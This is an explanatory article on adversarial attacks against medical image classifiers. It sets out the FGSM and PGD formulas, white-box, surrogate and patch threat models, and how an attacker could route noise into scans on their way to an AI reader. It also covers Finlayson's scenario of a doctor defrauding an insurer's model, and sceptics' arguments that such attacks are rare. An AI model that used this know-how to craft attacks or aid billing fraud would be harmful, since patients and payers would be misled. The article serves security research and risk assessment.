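# Adversarial examples in medical imaging: does being invisible to clinicians make an attack a practical threat?

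## What an adversarial example is and where AI reads medical images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In medical imaging, the input is a scan, a tissue slide or a photograph of the eye or skin, and the wrong output is a missed disease or a false detection of one. Image classifiers combine evidence from many thousands of pixels, so very small changes to individual pixels can together change the output, sometimes without a doctor being able to see any difference in the image.

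Spammers had long added innocent words to their messages to get past spam filters when Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and other computer-vision researchers described the same weakness in image-classifying neural networks in 2013 and 2014. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues applied the idea to medicine by attacking three diagnostic models that they had built themselves. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether an alteration that clinicians cannot see is a practical danger or a laboratory result. The answer depends partly on how the alteration works and partly on who looks at the image after the AI system has processed it.

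### From pixels to a probability

To a computer, a greyscale scan is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. An image classifier is a long formula that takes in the whole grid and gives out one number for each disease it covers. Most medical classifiers are deep neural networks. A network of this kind multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as setting negative sums to zero, and hands the results to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with weights of its own. What comes out of the last layer is a score, z. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

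p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2 gives 12% and +2 gives 88%. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software flags any image whose probability is above it.

To train the network's weights, developers run labelled images through it and compute a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. They then compute the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same calculus to keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.

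### How an attacker calculates the change

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. For a clean image x with the correct label y, the altered image is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, the change added to the image pixel by pixel. The altered image is an adversarial example if the model's answer for it differs from y and the distance between the two images is no more than ε (epsilon), the perturbation limit. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 0.02 allows every pixel in the image to change by up to 0.02.

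The simplest recipe for finding δ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used it against models for eye, chest and cancer images. In one line it is:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x; θ), y ) )

In this formula, f is the network, θ is its weights, and f(x; θ) is its output for the image x. The loss L compares that output with the correct label y. The gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓ, gives each pixel a number that is positive if brightening the pixel would make the answer worse and negative if darkening it would. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε and adding the result to x moves every pixel the full permitted distance in the direction that makes the answer worse, which produces the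 altered image x′.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, repeats the step:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xᵢ; θ), y ) ) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, α is the size of one step, and clip returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit. Repetition helps because the network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the most harmful direction at the start may not be the most harmful a few steps later. Bortsova and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.02. A pixel can reach that limit in two steps, so the other 18 allow for changes of direction.

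### A worked example on a linear model

A model with a single layer shows why such small changes add up. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose the image measures 512 × 512 pixels, a common size for a CT slice, and each weight is either 0.0005 or −0.0005. Suppose also that a healthy patient's score is −1.99, which gives a 12% probability of disease.

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02. He adds 0.02 where the weight is positive and subtracts 0.02 where it is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.02 × 0.0005, or 0.00001, but the changes to all 262,144 pixels together raise it by 2.62. The new score is 0.63, and the probability of disease is 65%.

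If a coin flip decides the direction at each pixel instead, the changes are as large as before, but about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The sum of n random contributions of equal size typically grows with the square root of n, and the square root of 262,144 is 512. The score therefore moves by about 512 × 0.00001, or 0.005, and the probability stays at 12%. The calculated noise moves the score about 512 times as far. Random noise could match it only with changes of about 10 per pixel, far outside a scale that may run from −1 to 1.

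This is why a grainy scan from an old machine does not usually behave like an attack. An attack works because of its pattern of plus and minus signs, which the attacker has to get from the model itself or from a similar one.

Real networks have many layers and are not linear, but Goodfellow's explanation, as Dong and colleagues summarise it, is that they behave linearly enough for small coordinated changes to add up across a high-dimensional input. Ilyas and colleagues later attributed the problem to the data. In their account, images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, networks learn to use them, and an attacker can change them without altering anything a person would rely on. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, noise that is not designed to fool the network should have little effect.

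Bortsova and colleagues tested that prediction on deep networks. They shuffled finished FGSM perturbations, moving the same pixel changes to random positions in the image, which preserves the amount of noise but destroys its pattern. Each pixel could change by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

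| Images | AUC, clean | AUC, calculated noise | AUC, same noise shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

On retinal photographs, the attacked model did worse than guessing, while the control, shuffled noise, lowered its score by 0.01. But when the researchers tripled the permitted change to 0.06, shuffled noise alone lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.73, so at that strength some of the attack's damage is ordinary loss of image quality.

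### What a limit of 0.02 means in grey levels

An epsilon can be interpreted only if its intensity scale is known. Software usually rescales brightness before the network receives the image, often to a range from −1 to 1. That range is 2 units wide, so an epsilon of 0.02 is 1% of it, or about 2.5 grey levels in an 8-bit image (values from 0 to 255) and 41 in a 12-bit image (0 to 4,095). On a scale from 0 to 1, the same epsilon is 2% of the range, or about 5 levels in 8 bits and 82 in 12. Finlayson and colleagues also report a limit of 0.02 but do not give the scale, so comparisons with Bortsova's attack are uncertain by a factor of two.

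Epsilon limits the numerical size of a perturbation. Dong and colleagues describe it as a bound that keeps the perturbation imperceptible, but the formulas don't account for human sight. Whether a person can see the change depends on the kind of image, the display and the viewer. At an epsilon of 0.02, Bortsova and colleagues could already see a subtle disturbance in chest X-rays when they compared the original and altered images side by side, but almost none in the retinal and tissue images.

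### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge matters because both formulas need a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, and computes the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals. The attacker can instead send the target many images and learn from its outputs, or train or obtain a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

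The linear example illustrates transfer. If the surrogate's weights agree in sign with the target's at three quarters of the pixels, the changes to the remaining quarter cancel a third of the effect of the others. The score then rises by 1.31 instead of 2.62, and the probability goes from 12% to 34%. With agreement at 60% of pixels, the probability reaches only 19%. A perturbation from an imperfect surrogate is weaker than a white-box one but can still be far stronger than random noise.

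Researchers use these terms differently. *SoK*, a review of research on healthcare AI security by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), adds a grey-box category between the two, in which the attacker knows something useful, such as the model's family or how it prepares its images, and may use that to build a surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues call surrogate attacks black-box even when the surrogate has the target's architecture and training data. A high success rate for a "black-box" attack may therefore depend on the attacker knowing a lot about the target.

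Instead of adding faint noise to the whole image, an attacker can use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that causes misclassification wherever it is placed in an image. The attacker optimises the patch over many images, positions, angles and sizes at once, so it does not have to be recalculated for each patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an eye doctor attaching one to the lens of a retinal camera, which would corrupt every picture before a computer stored it.

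Content alteration means adding or removing visible signs of disease in a real scan, such as painting in a tumour or erasing one. A noise attack leaves the patient's true condition visible, so a competent radiologist would still read the scan correctly. Content alteration makes the scan itself false, and a model that reports a painted tumour has described the pixels accurately. Bortsova and colleagues left such alterations out of their study because they believed attackers were more likely to use noise, since realistic edits were hard to make and control and often needed large training sets. That judgment reflects the image generators of 2020. A fabricated image is a scan generated entirely by AI, with no patient behind it.

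### The jobs that AI does in care

The harm an adversarial example can do depends on how the model is used. Software used as a second reader marks suspicious areas or gives a probability, and a clinician reads the same scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, calls one such type "radiological computer-assisted detection and diagnosis software". The FDA has a separate type for triage and notification software, which processes scans before anyone has opened them and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, up the queue. If an attack hides a bleed from the triage software, the patient loses time, but a clinician still reads the scan in its ordinary turn.

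A filter would remove scans it scores as normal from the clinician's list, so nobody would look at an abnormal scan that it wrongly scored as normal. An autonomous reader gives a result that others act on without a clinician reading the image. The FDA permitted the first autonomous reader, for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018.

The last job is confirming diagnoses for the payer, the insurer or public programme that pays the bill. Finlayson and colleagues expected payers to require an algorithm's confirmation of certain diagnoses before paying the provider, the hospital or doctor who delivers the care and bills for it. In their hypothetical example, an insurer runs every photograph of a suspicious mole through a model to confirm that surgery is necessary. Here the clinician, who catches the model's mistakes in the other jobs, may want it to make one.

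Many devices of this general kind are on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list, 1,230 of them (about 76%) in radiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) dates the total to the agency's update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions through 29 June. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports an independent count of the list to the end of 2025, which found 1,094 radiology devices among 1,430, also about 76%.

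The figure of 1,230 comes from FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a list the agency says is not comprehensive, since staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The list classes a device as "radiology" if the radiology panel led its review. The category therefore includes whole MRI and ultrasound machines and programs for planning radiotherapy, none of which need give a probability of disease, and it leaves out devices that the eye and pathology panels handled. Authorisation also does not show that a device is in use. When Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 American healthcare workers, 64% reported AI in electronic health records and 47% in administrative work, but relatively few mentioned medical imaging. Only about 13 were physicians, compared with 26 nurses and 16 pharmacists, so the survey is weak evidence about radiology departments.

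### The path of a scan

A chest X-ray leaves the machine as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard for formatting medical images and sending them between hospital computers. The file goes to the PACS, which stores the hospital's scans and delivers them to viewing screens. The PACS, or a routing program beside it, sends a copy to the AI software, which may run on a hospital server or at a cloud company. The software shrinks the image to the size the network accepts, rescales the brightness, runs the network and returns a result, which may be a flag in the work queue, a probability or an outline around a suspicious area. The clinician opens the scan from the PACS, with or without the AI result alongside, and writes a report. Billing staff turn the report into diagnosis and procedure codes, and the claim goes to the payer, who may ask for test results or images as proof.

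Images reach the AI by different routes. Some AI runs inside the scanner. In telemedicine, patients may send in photographs they took themselves, which gives them control over the input that they lack in a hospital.

Several of these links are weak. Chang and colleagues list the PACS and outdated operating systems among the known weaknesses that criminals exploit in hospitals. Bortsova and colleagues point out that DICOM dates from before cybersecurity was a concern, and they cite a 2020 investigation by the security firm CybelAngel that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers. But reading a file on an exposed server is much easier than altering the specific copy that an AI system is about to process. Chang's respondents rated cybercriminals the most capable of altering the data that goes into a healthcare model, followed by healthcare practitioners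 and cloud providers, with patients far behind. These ratings are opinions about feasibility, and few of the respondents work with imaging AI.

Whom the attacker needs to deceive also depends on where along the path the image is altered. If the attacker changes the file before it reaches the PACS, the clinician sees the altered image too, so invisibility matters a lot. If the attacker changes only the copy sent from the PACS to the AI software, the clinician sees the original. The perturbation could then be as coarse as the attacker liked, and the clinician's only clue would be an AI output that didn't fit the scan. If the attacker alters the image after the report, on its way to the payer, the original remains in the hospital's archive, where someone could compare the two.

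The formulas leave all of this out. They assume that the attacker changes the network's input directly, as Bortsova and colleagues state in their threat model. A perturbation added at the scanner has to survive the shrinking and rescaling before it reaches the network.

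## The view that medicine is a likely early target

Finlayson and colleagues (2018) argued that medicine is a likely early target because an adversarial example requires only the chance to submit an image, and many of the people who submit images in health care have a financial interest in the result. For example, a doctor who sends an insurer a photograph of a mole can change what the insurer's software receives without hacking into a computer system. Three of the four researchers then made the argument in *Science*, with co-authors from Harvard Law School and the MIT Media Lab. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) called health care "a plausible ground zero" for adversarial examples in real-world practice.

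### Three classifiers under attack

The 2018 experiment covered three diagnoses, with a separate model for each. The first model detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in retinal photographs, at a stage that needs a specialist. The second detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in magnified photographs of moles. The researchers modelled each on a well-known published system. They built all three by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, on public medical images. The models were typical of research at the time, but they were not commercial products.

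The researchers used PGD, a repeated-step attack, with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.02. For the black-box version, they computed the noise on a surrogate model they had trained themselves. They also made white-box and black-box adversarial patches. As a control for the patches, they shrank ordinary images that the model had scored highest for the wrong diagnosis by the same factor and pasted them on instead.

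The table gives the accuracy of each model, with its AUC in brackets.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Noise, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Noise, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |
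| Ordinary image as patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

Random guessing would get about half the images right, so an accuracy of 0% means that the attacker controlled the answer every time. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100% under the white-box noise, compared with 90% to 96% on clean images. A safety rule that sends only uncertain cases to a human would therefore have missed the altered images.

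When attackers had no access to the target model, the visible patch reduced accuracy more than the invisible noise on two of the three tasks. The difference was largest for moles, where the model classified 37.9% of the noisy images correctly but only 1.4% of the patched ones.

Finlayson and colleagues stress how much stronger the computed patches were than the ordinary ones, and the accuracy figures support this. Measured by AUC, however, an ordinary pasted image was enough to bring the X-ray and mole models down to roughly the level of guessing. Accuracy can stay high when that happens if healthy images greatly outnumber diseased ones, because a model that calls nearly everything healthy is still usually right. The computed patch went further and made both models reliably wrong, which is what a fraudster would want.

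The evidence that the noise was invisible is weaker. Finlayson and colleagues judged all the attacks "qualitatively" imperceptible to humans, but they report no test with clinicians. The *Science* article illustrates the attack with a benign mole that the model classifies as benign with more than 99% confidence, and as malignant with 100% confidence after the noise is added. The figure shows the noise multiplied by 0.04, twice the limit of 0.02 in the earlier paper. The two may be the same size, since the earlier paper gives no intensity scale and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

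The black-box results also assume that the attacker's surrogate has the same architecture as the target, which is generous. Finlayson and colleagues thought a real attacker could arrange this, and their reason is part of their argument about medicine.

### Why medicine in particular

Similar attacks work on image classifiers in every field, so the experiment doesn't show that medicine is an especially likely target. The argument for that rests on how health care works. In the United States, the diagnosis code on a claim often determines how much the provider receives. Finlayson and colleagues expected payers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm the diagnosis. If that happened, anyone who could manipulate the algorithm unnoticed could redirect billions of dollars. Health care fraud is already a $250 billion industry, by an estimate they cite in *Science*. They saw a similar risk in drug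 trials, because the FDA had shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment had worked. A company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment to get the tumour measurements it wanted.

Software now helps decide payment, as predicted. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65. An 83-year-old man in Seattle who was refused a steroid injection for his back learned only at the third refusal that an AI system had made the decision. The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined would also require the payer's software to read the medical image itself.

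They next argue that the right answer is often in dispute. Specialists disagree even on well-defined tasks, and a photograph alone may not show whether a mole is cancerous. If an attacker alters only such ambiguous images, a second expert has no firm basis for calling the result wrong. A second opinion from software is also most useful in these cases.

Standardised images make the attacker's work easier. To fool a self-driving car, a doctored road sign has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Some researchers argued in 2017 that this might prevent adversarial examples from being a practical threat. Medical staff, by contrast, position the patient and set the exposure by protocol, so the attacker knows roughly what the image will look like.

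Later writers have gone further and described medical models as weaker than others. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, repeats the point about standardisation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from the same year, cites experiments in which changes limited to 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that limit is about one grey level in an 8-bit image. According to *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper on attacks aimed at the diseased part of a scan, Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images need less noise than attacks on everyday photographs, but that the altered images are also highly detectable because the noise spreads far outside the diseased area.

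In 2018, nearly all the most successful medical classifiers were fine-tuned versions of a few stock networks, as were the three in the experiment, so an attacker could guess a classifier's design. Finlayson and colleagues expected that attackers would rarely need to guess, because peer review would push developers to publish their designs. However, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most manufacturers do not disclose which machine-learning technique a device uses, and many entries in its own table of authorised devices are marked as best guesses. This lack of disclosure does not rule out a surrogate attack, but it makes the favourable conditions of the 2018 test harder to assume.

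The last main premise is that hospitals are slow to repair their software. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with the ICD, the international dictionary of disease codes. The tenth edition came out in 1990, yet in 2013 most American hospitals were still using the ninth, from 1978. By one estimate, switching cost a large health centre up to $20 million. The comparison is loose, because a new set of codes affects everyone who writes or reads a bill, while a company that runs its model in the cloud can replace it without changing the hospital's systems. Evidence on the devices themselves is more relevant. Mitra and colleagues found that the camera used with version 2.3 of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, comes with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in January 2020. Large devices such as scanners also have long lives and may run outdated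 hardware and software, according to *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US government.

Old software of this kind helps an intruder reach an image on its way to the model. The dishonest dermatologist doesn't need that help because he has the image from the start, but he would benefit from a model that stays in use for years after someone has learned to fool it.

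### Why a fraudster would want the noise to be invisible

If an insurer pays for mole removal only when its model classifies the photograph as malignant, the simplest way to cheat is to submit a picture of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected fraudsters to start with this method.

Insurers could fairly easily counter fraud that uses another patient's images. Skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare each new picture with the patient's earlier ones and search past claims for the same mole under another name. Auditors could check that the pictures come from the right patients.

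A photograph altered with adversarial noise passes all of these checks. It shows the patient's own mole, with every identifying mark, and nobody has submitted it before. An auditor who opens the file sees an ordinary picture, but may still wonder why the model called the mole malignant if it looks plainly harmless. A careful fraudster therefore alters only photographs of borderline moles, about which two dermatologists might disagree anyway. The invisible noise keeps the auditor from seeing that the picture was altered, but the fraudster also needs a doubtful diagnosis so that the auditor can't tell the answer is wrong.

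This is the best reason to think that invisibility has practical value. Coarse noise might fool the model just as well, but the first human audit would catch it. In the *Science* article's account, fraudsters would start by swapping images and would have reason to add noise, which is harder, only once insurers checked identities. The article adds that ordinary software could package the technique, so users would not need to understand the mathematics.

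Noise does not, however, hide how often a doctor operates. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, and suggest that such a doctor could use noise to keep defrauding an insurer "in perpetuity". The noise would get each photograph past the model, but an insurer that compared doctors could still see, without examining the images, that one had far more borderline moles classified as malignant than the rest. The method therefore better suits a fraudster who gradually takes a little extra from many doubtful cases than one who operates on everybody.

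Some ways of steering a model involve no false data. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating an image to a well-chosen angle can make a classifier misread it. A dermatologist, who may hold the camera at any angle, could take several pictures, run them through a surrogate model and submit the one that scores highest. Finlayson and colleagues call adding computed noise overt fraud, but say that rotation could fall into an "ethical gray zone". They did not test rotation on their own mole classifier, which had been trained on images rotated to every angle and so should have been harder to fool this way.

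They found the same grey area in the billing practices of 2019. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has still chosen the input to get a particular output. The doctor may even be acting for the patient's good, so if adversarial examples reach medicine this way, the first people to use them may not think of themselves as attackers. The article gives the hypothetical example of a physician who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and words the record so that an insurer's risk model will approve it. In the accompanying figure, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and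 "abuse" with "dependence" turns a high risk score into a low one.

### The search for a real case

All of this was a forecast. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks "have yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute to which two of the authors belonged, said at the time that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant real-world impact in any field.

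Searches of news reports, the web and research databases up to December 2026 found one claimed noise attack on a diagnostic AI system in use, but no confirmation of it. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack on an unnamed hospital trust in the east of England, which, according to the report, the trust confirmed in May 2026. An intruder reportedly used a compromised account to add a single noise pattern, of at most 4 grey levels out of 255, to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays on their way from the PACS to the AI software. The pattern reportedly made the software miss disease, but little harm followed because radiologists read every scan anyway.

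The scenario is technically plausible, but the page names no author, vendor or source. Two of its details are also hard to reconcile. The noise reportedly produced confident negative results, yet the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because too many scores had drifted to the middle of the range. Until the trust or a regulator confirms the story, it can't count as a documented case.

Other sources that might have recorded a real adversarial attack on medical imaging do not mention one. Chase and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the threats to AI devices but cite no incident in that part of their report. In their discussion of cloud services, they name the ransomware attack on Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, by Behrends, reports on a session about AI security at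 the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. The real event that speakers described there was the 2021 ransomware attack on the Irish health service, while the manipulated scans came from researchers' demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, put five incidents from early 2026 in its group for cybersecurity and adversarial misuse. Its description of the group mentions spam, stolen credentials and jailbreaks but no medical images.

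Researchers still describe the threat as something that could happen. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls the economic incentives "real", but its examples describe what might happen to an insurance claim or a screening scan. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) says that an attack "could theoretically" suppress the detection of disease. Meanwhile, laboratory work has moved on to new targets. *No Evidence of Disease* (2026), for example, studies attacks on AI that writes chest CT reports.

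The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence here than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. A successful noise attack looks like an ordinary AI result, or like an ordinary AI error if someone notices the mistake, and even ordinary errors are poorly reported. Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, found only 295 separate health-related AI incidents in public repositories for 2012 to 2025, and concluded that many more go unreported. Still, a fraud can come to light without anyone spotting the noise, through an accomplice who talks, software found on a seized computer or an original image in the hospital archive that doesn't match the one submitted with the claim. Apparently none of this has happened since 2018, which is some evidence against such attacks having occurred.

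The absence of adversarial noise is weaker evidence against the escalation argument than against the broader claim that medicine would be an early target. Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to turn to noise only after payers had begun to run images through classifiers and to check whose images they were. Where a payer does neither, a fraudster has no reason to use noise, so its absence is little evidence of what he would do if the payer started doing both.

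## The view that invisible noise is a poor weapon

Sceptics attribute the lack of real cases to criminals having easier ways to get what they want. They also point out that noise does not hide the disease, so a doctor who looks at the scan can see that the AI is wrong. A separate objection is that the word "attack" assumes that whoever alters the image is in the wrong.

### Attackers rarely need to be invisible

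In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and could only attack with changes no human could detect. They found none, but had more success when they relaxed the requirement that the changes be undetectable. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had published the FGSM attack four years earlier.

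| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that looks genuine | Disguising a banned person's face while security guards watch |
| Submit anything that delivers a particular message or function | Spam and malware |
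| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture, so the pirate has no reason to use only faint noise. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Other researchers had imagined altering a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller noticed the mismatch. An ordinary forgery, which fools the teller too, might serve the thief better.

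The attacker may not have to alter anything. He can submit unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The mole classifier that Finlayson and colleagues built was wrong on about 12% of unaltered images, so a dermatologist who submitted every harmless mole could expect it to classify some as malignant. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. In his view, security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. By that standard, noise is far more useful to a fraudster, since it made the mole classifier give the wrong answer every time when the attacker had full access to the model.

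Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) based their argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* on the simple tricks that attackers mostly use in practice. When they presented the work in 2023, they reported finding no adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They had also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing sites, which are built to steal passwords and other private data. In July 2022 alone, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades.

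This sample would probably have missed a successful gradient attack, because the researchers examined only pages that had left the software unsure. Such an attack can make a model confident in the wrong answer, as the noise did in Finlayson's experiment. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their evidence about the effort an attack takes is more persuasive. Researchers usually measure that effort in queries, the number of times the attacker tries an input on the model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Human time and expertise are therefore a large part of the effort, yet of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four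 leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) repeat the argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They note that the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues has more than 18,000 citations, but they find a "striking absence" of documented cases in which gradient-based adversarial examples caused harm in a working system. They add that the risk may grow as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems. Medical research has a similar imbalance. Chang and colleagues found that about 39% of 109 studies of healthcare AI security dealt with adversarial examples and only about 7% with the availability of AI models, although the attacks hospitals have actually suffered are ransomware, which makes systems unavailable.

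*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for software that monitors networks for intruders. One of its reasons is that measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. That reason does not apply to medical images, where an attacker can change every pixel independently.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that getting into a hospital's systems and altering a scan unnoticed takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record to the same effect. They think hospitals have so far been spared adversarial attacks because these offer criminals little benefit for a lot of work.

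That argument is good when the attacker is an intruder who wants a patient to get the wrong diagnosis. It is weaker when the attacker is a dishonest doctor, who writes the record and can already lie in it. In Finlayson's scenario, the insurer runs the photograph through its own model because it does not take the doctor's word, so a false record would not be enough. Raff and colleagues also treat the medical attack as white-box, which they consider impractical. But Finlayson and colleagues also fooled their models with attacks built on surrogate models, and Raff and colleagues rate attacks of this type as "realistic" in their table when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model or none.

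#### What an audit requires

On Gilmer's scale, audits require less than invisible changes from a medical fraudster, though they are the main reason to think he needs them. If an insurer checks nothing, the fraudster can submit any picture that looks like a real mole. If the insurer checks identities, the picture has to show the patient's own mole, but the fraudster can still crop it, blur it slightly or change the lighting, as long as it looks like an ordinary clinical photograph. The change would have to be undetectable only if the auditor had the original for comparison, and then a program could subtract one file from the other and find even the faintest noise.

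The fraudster therefore needs an image that arouses no suspicion, and faint noise is one way to get it. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety helps an attacker, who can more easily deny what he did and may be able to continue longer before anyone notices. Both advantages matter a great deal to someone who plans to submit false claims for years. They would also matter to a drug company that altered its trial scans, since Finlayson and colleagues point out that the noise could go unnoticed even if the company later released the images publicly.

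Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, agree that critics had good reason to ask "so what?" about earlier demonstrations, but describe uses in which the harm depends on the image looking normal. In one, a seller alters a product picture to mislead an AI shopping assistant, and the picture has to look routine in case an auditor inspects it later. Their experiments used general-purpose AI models, not diagnostic ones, but an altered medical image would similarly have to look routine to an insurer's auditor.

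#### When a defence is worth its cost

The sceptics also doubt the value of defending against faint noise. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a model that reads handwritten digits. The defence was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but it failed every time the team altered only the background and left the digits readable.

Models that resist attacks, which researchers call robust, also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Raff and colleagues calculated how much accuracy is worth giving up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is equally accurate on attacks and normal inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then have these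 error rates:

ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

robust: 1 − A + z

The two models are equally accurate when z = pA, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, p is the share of inputs attacked, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training it. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points.

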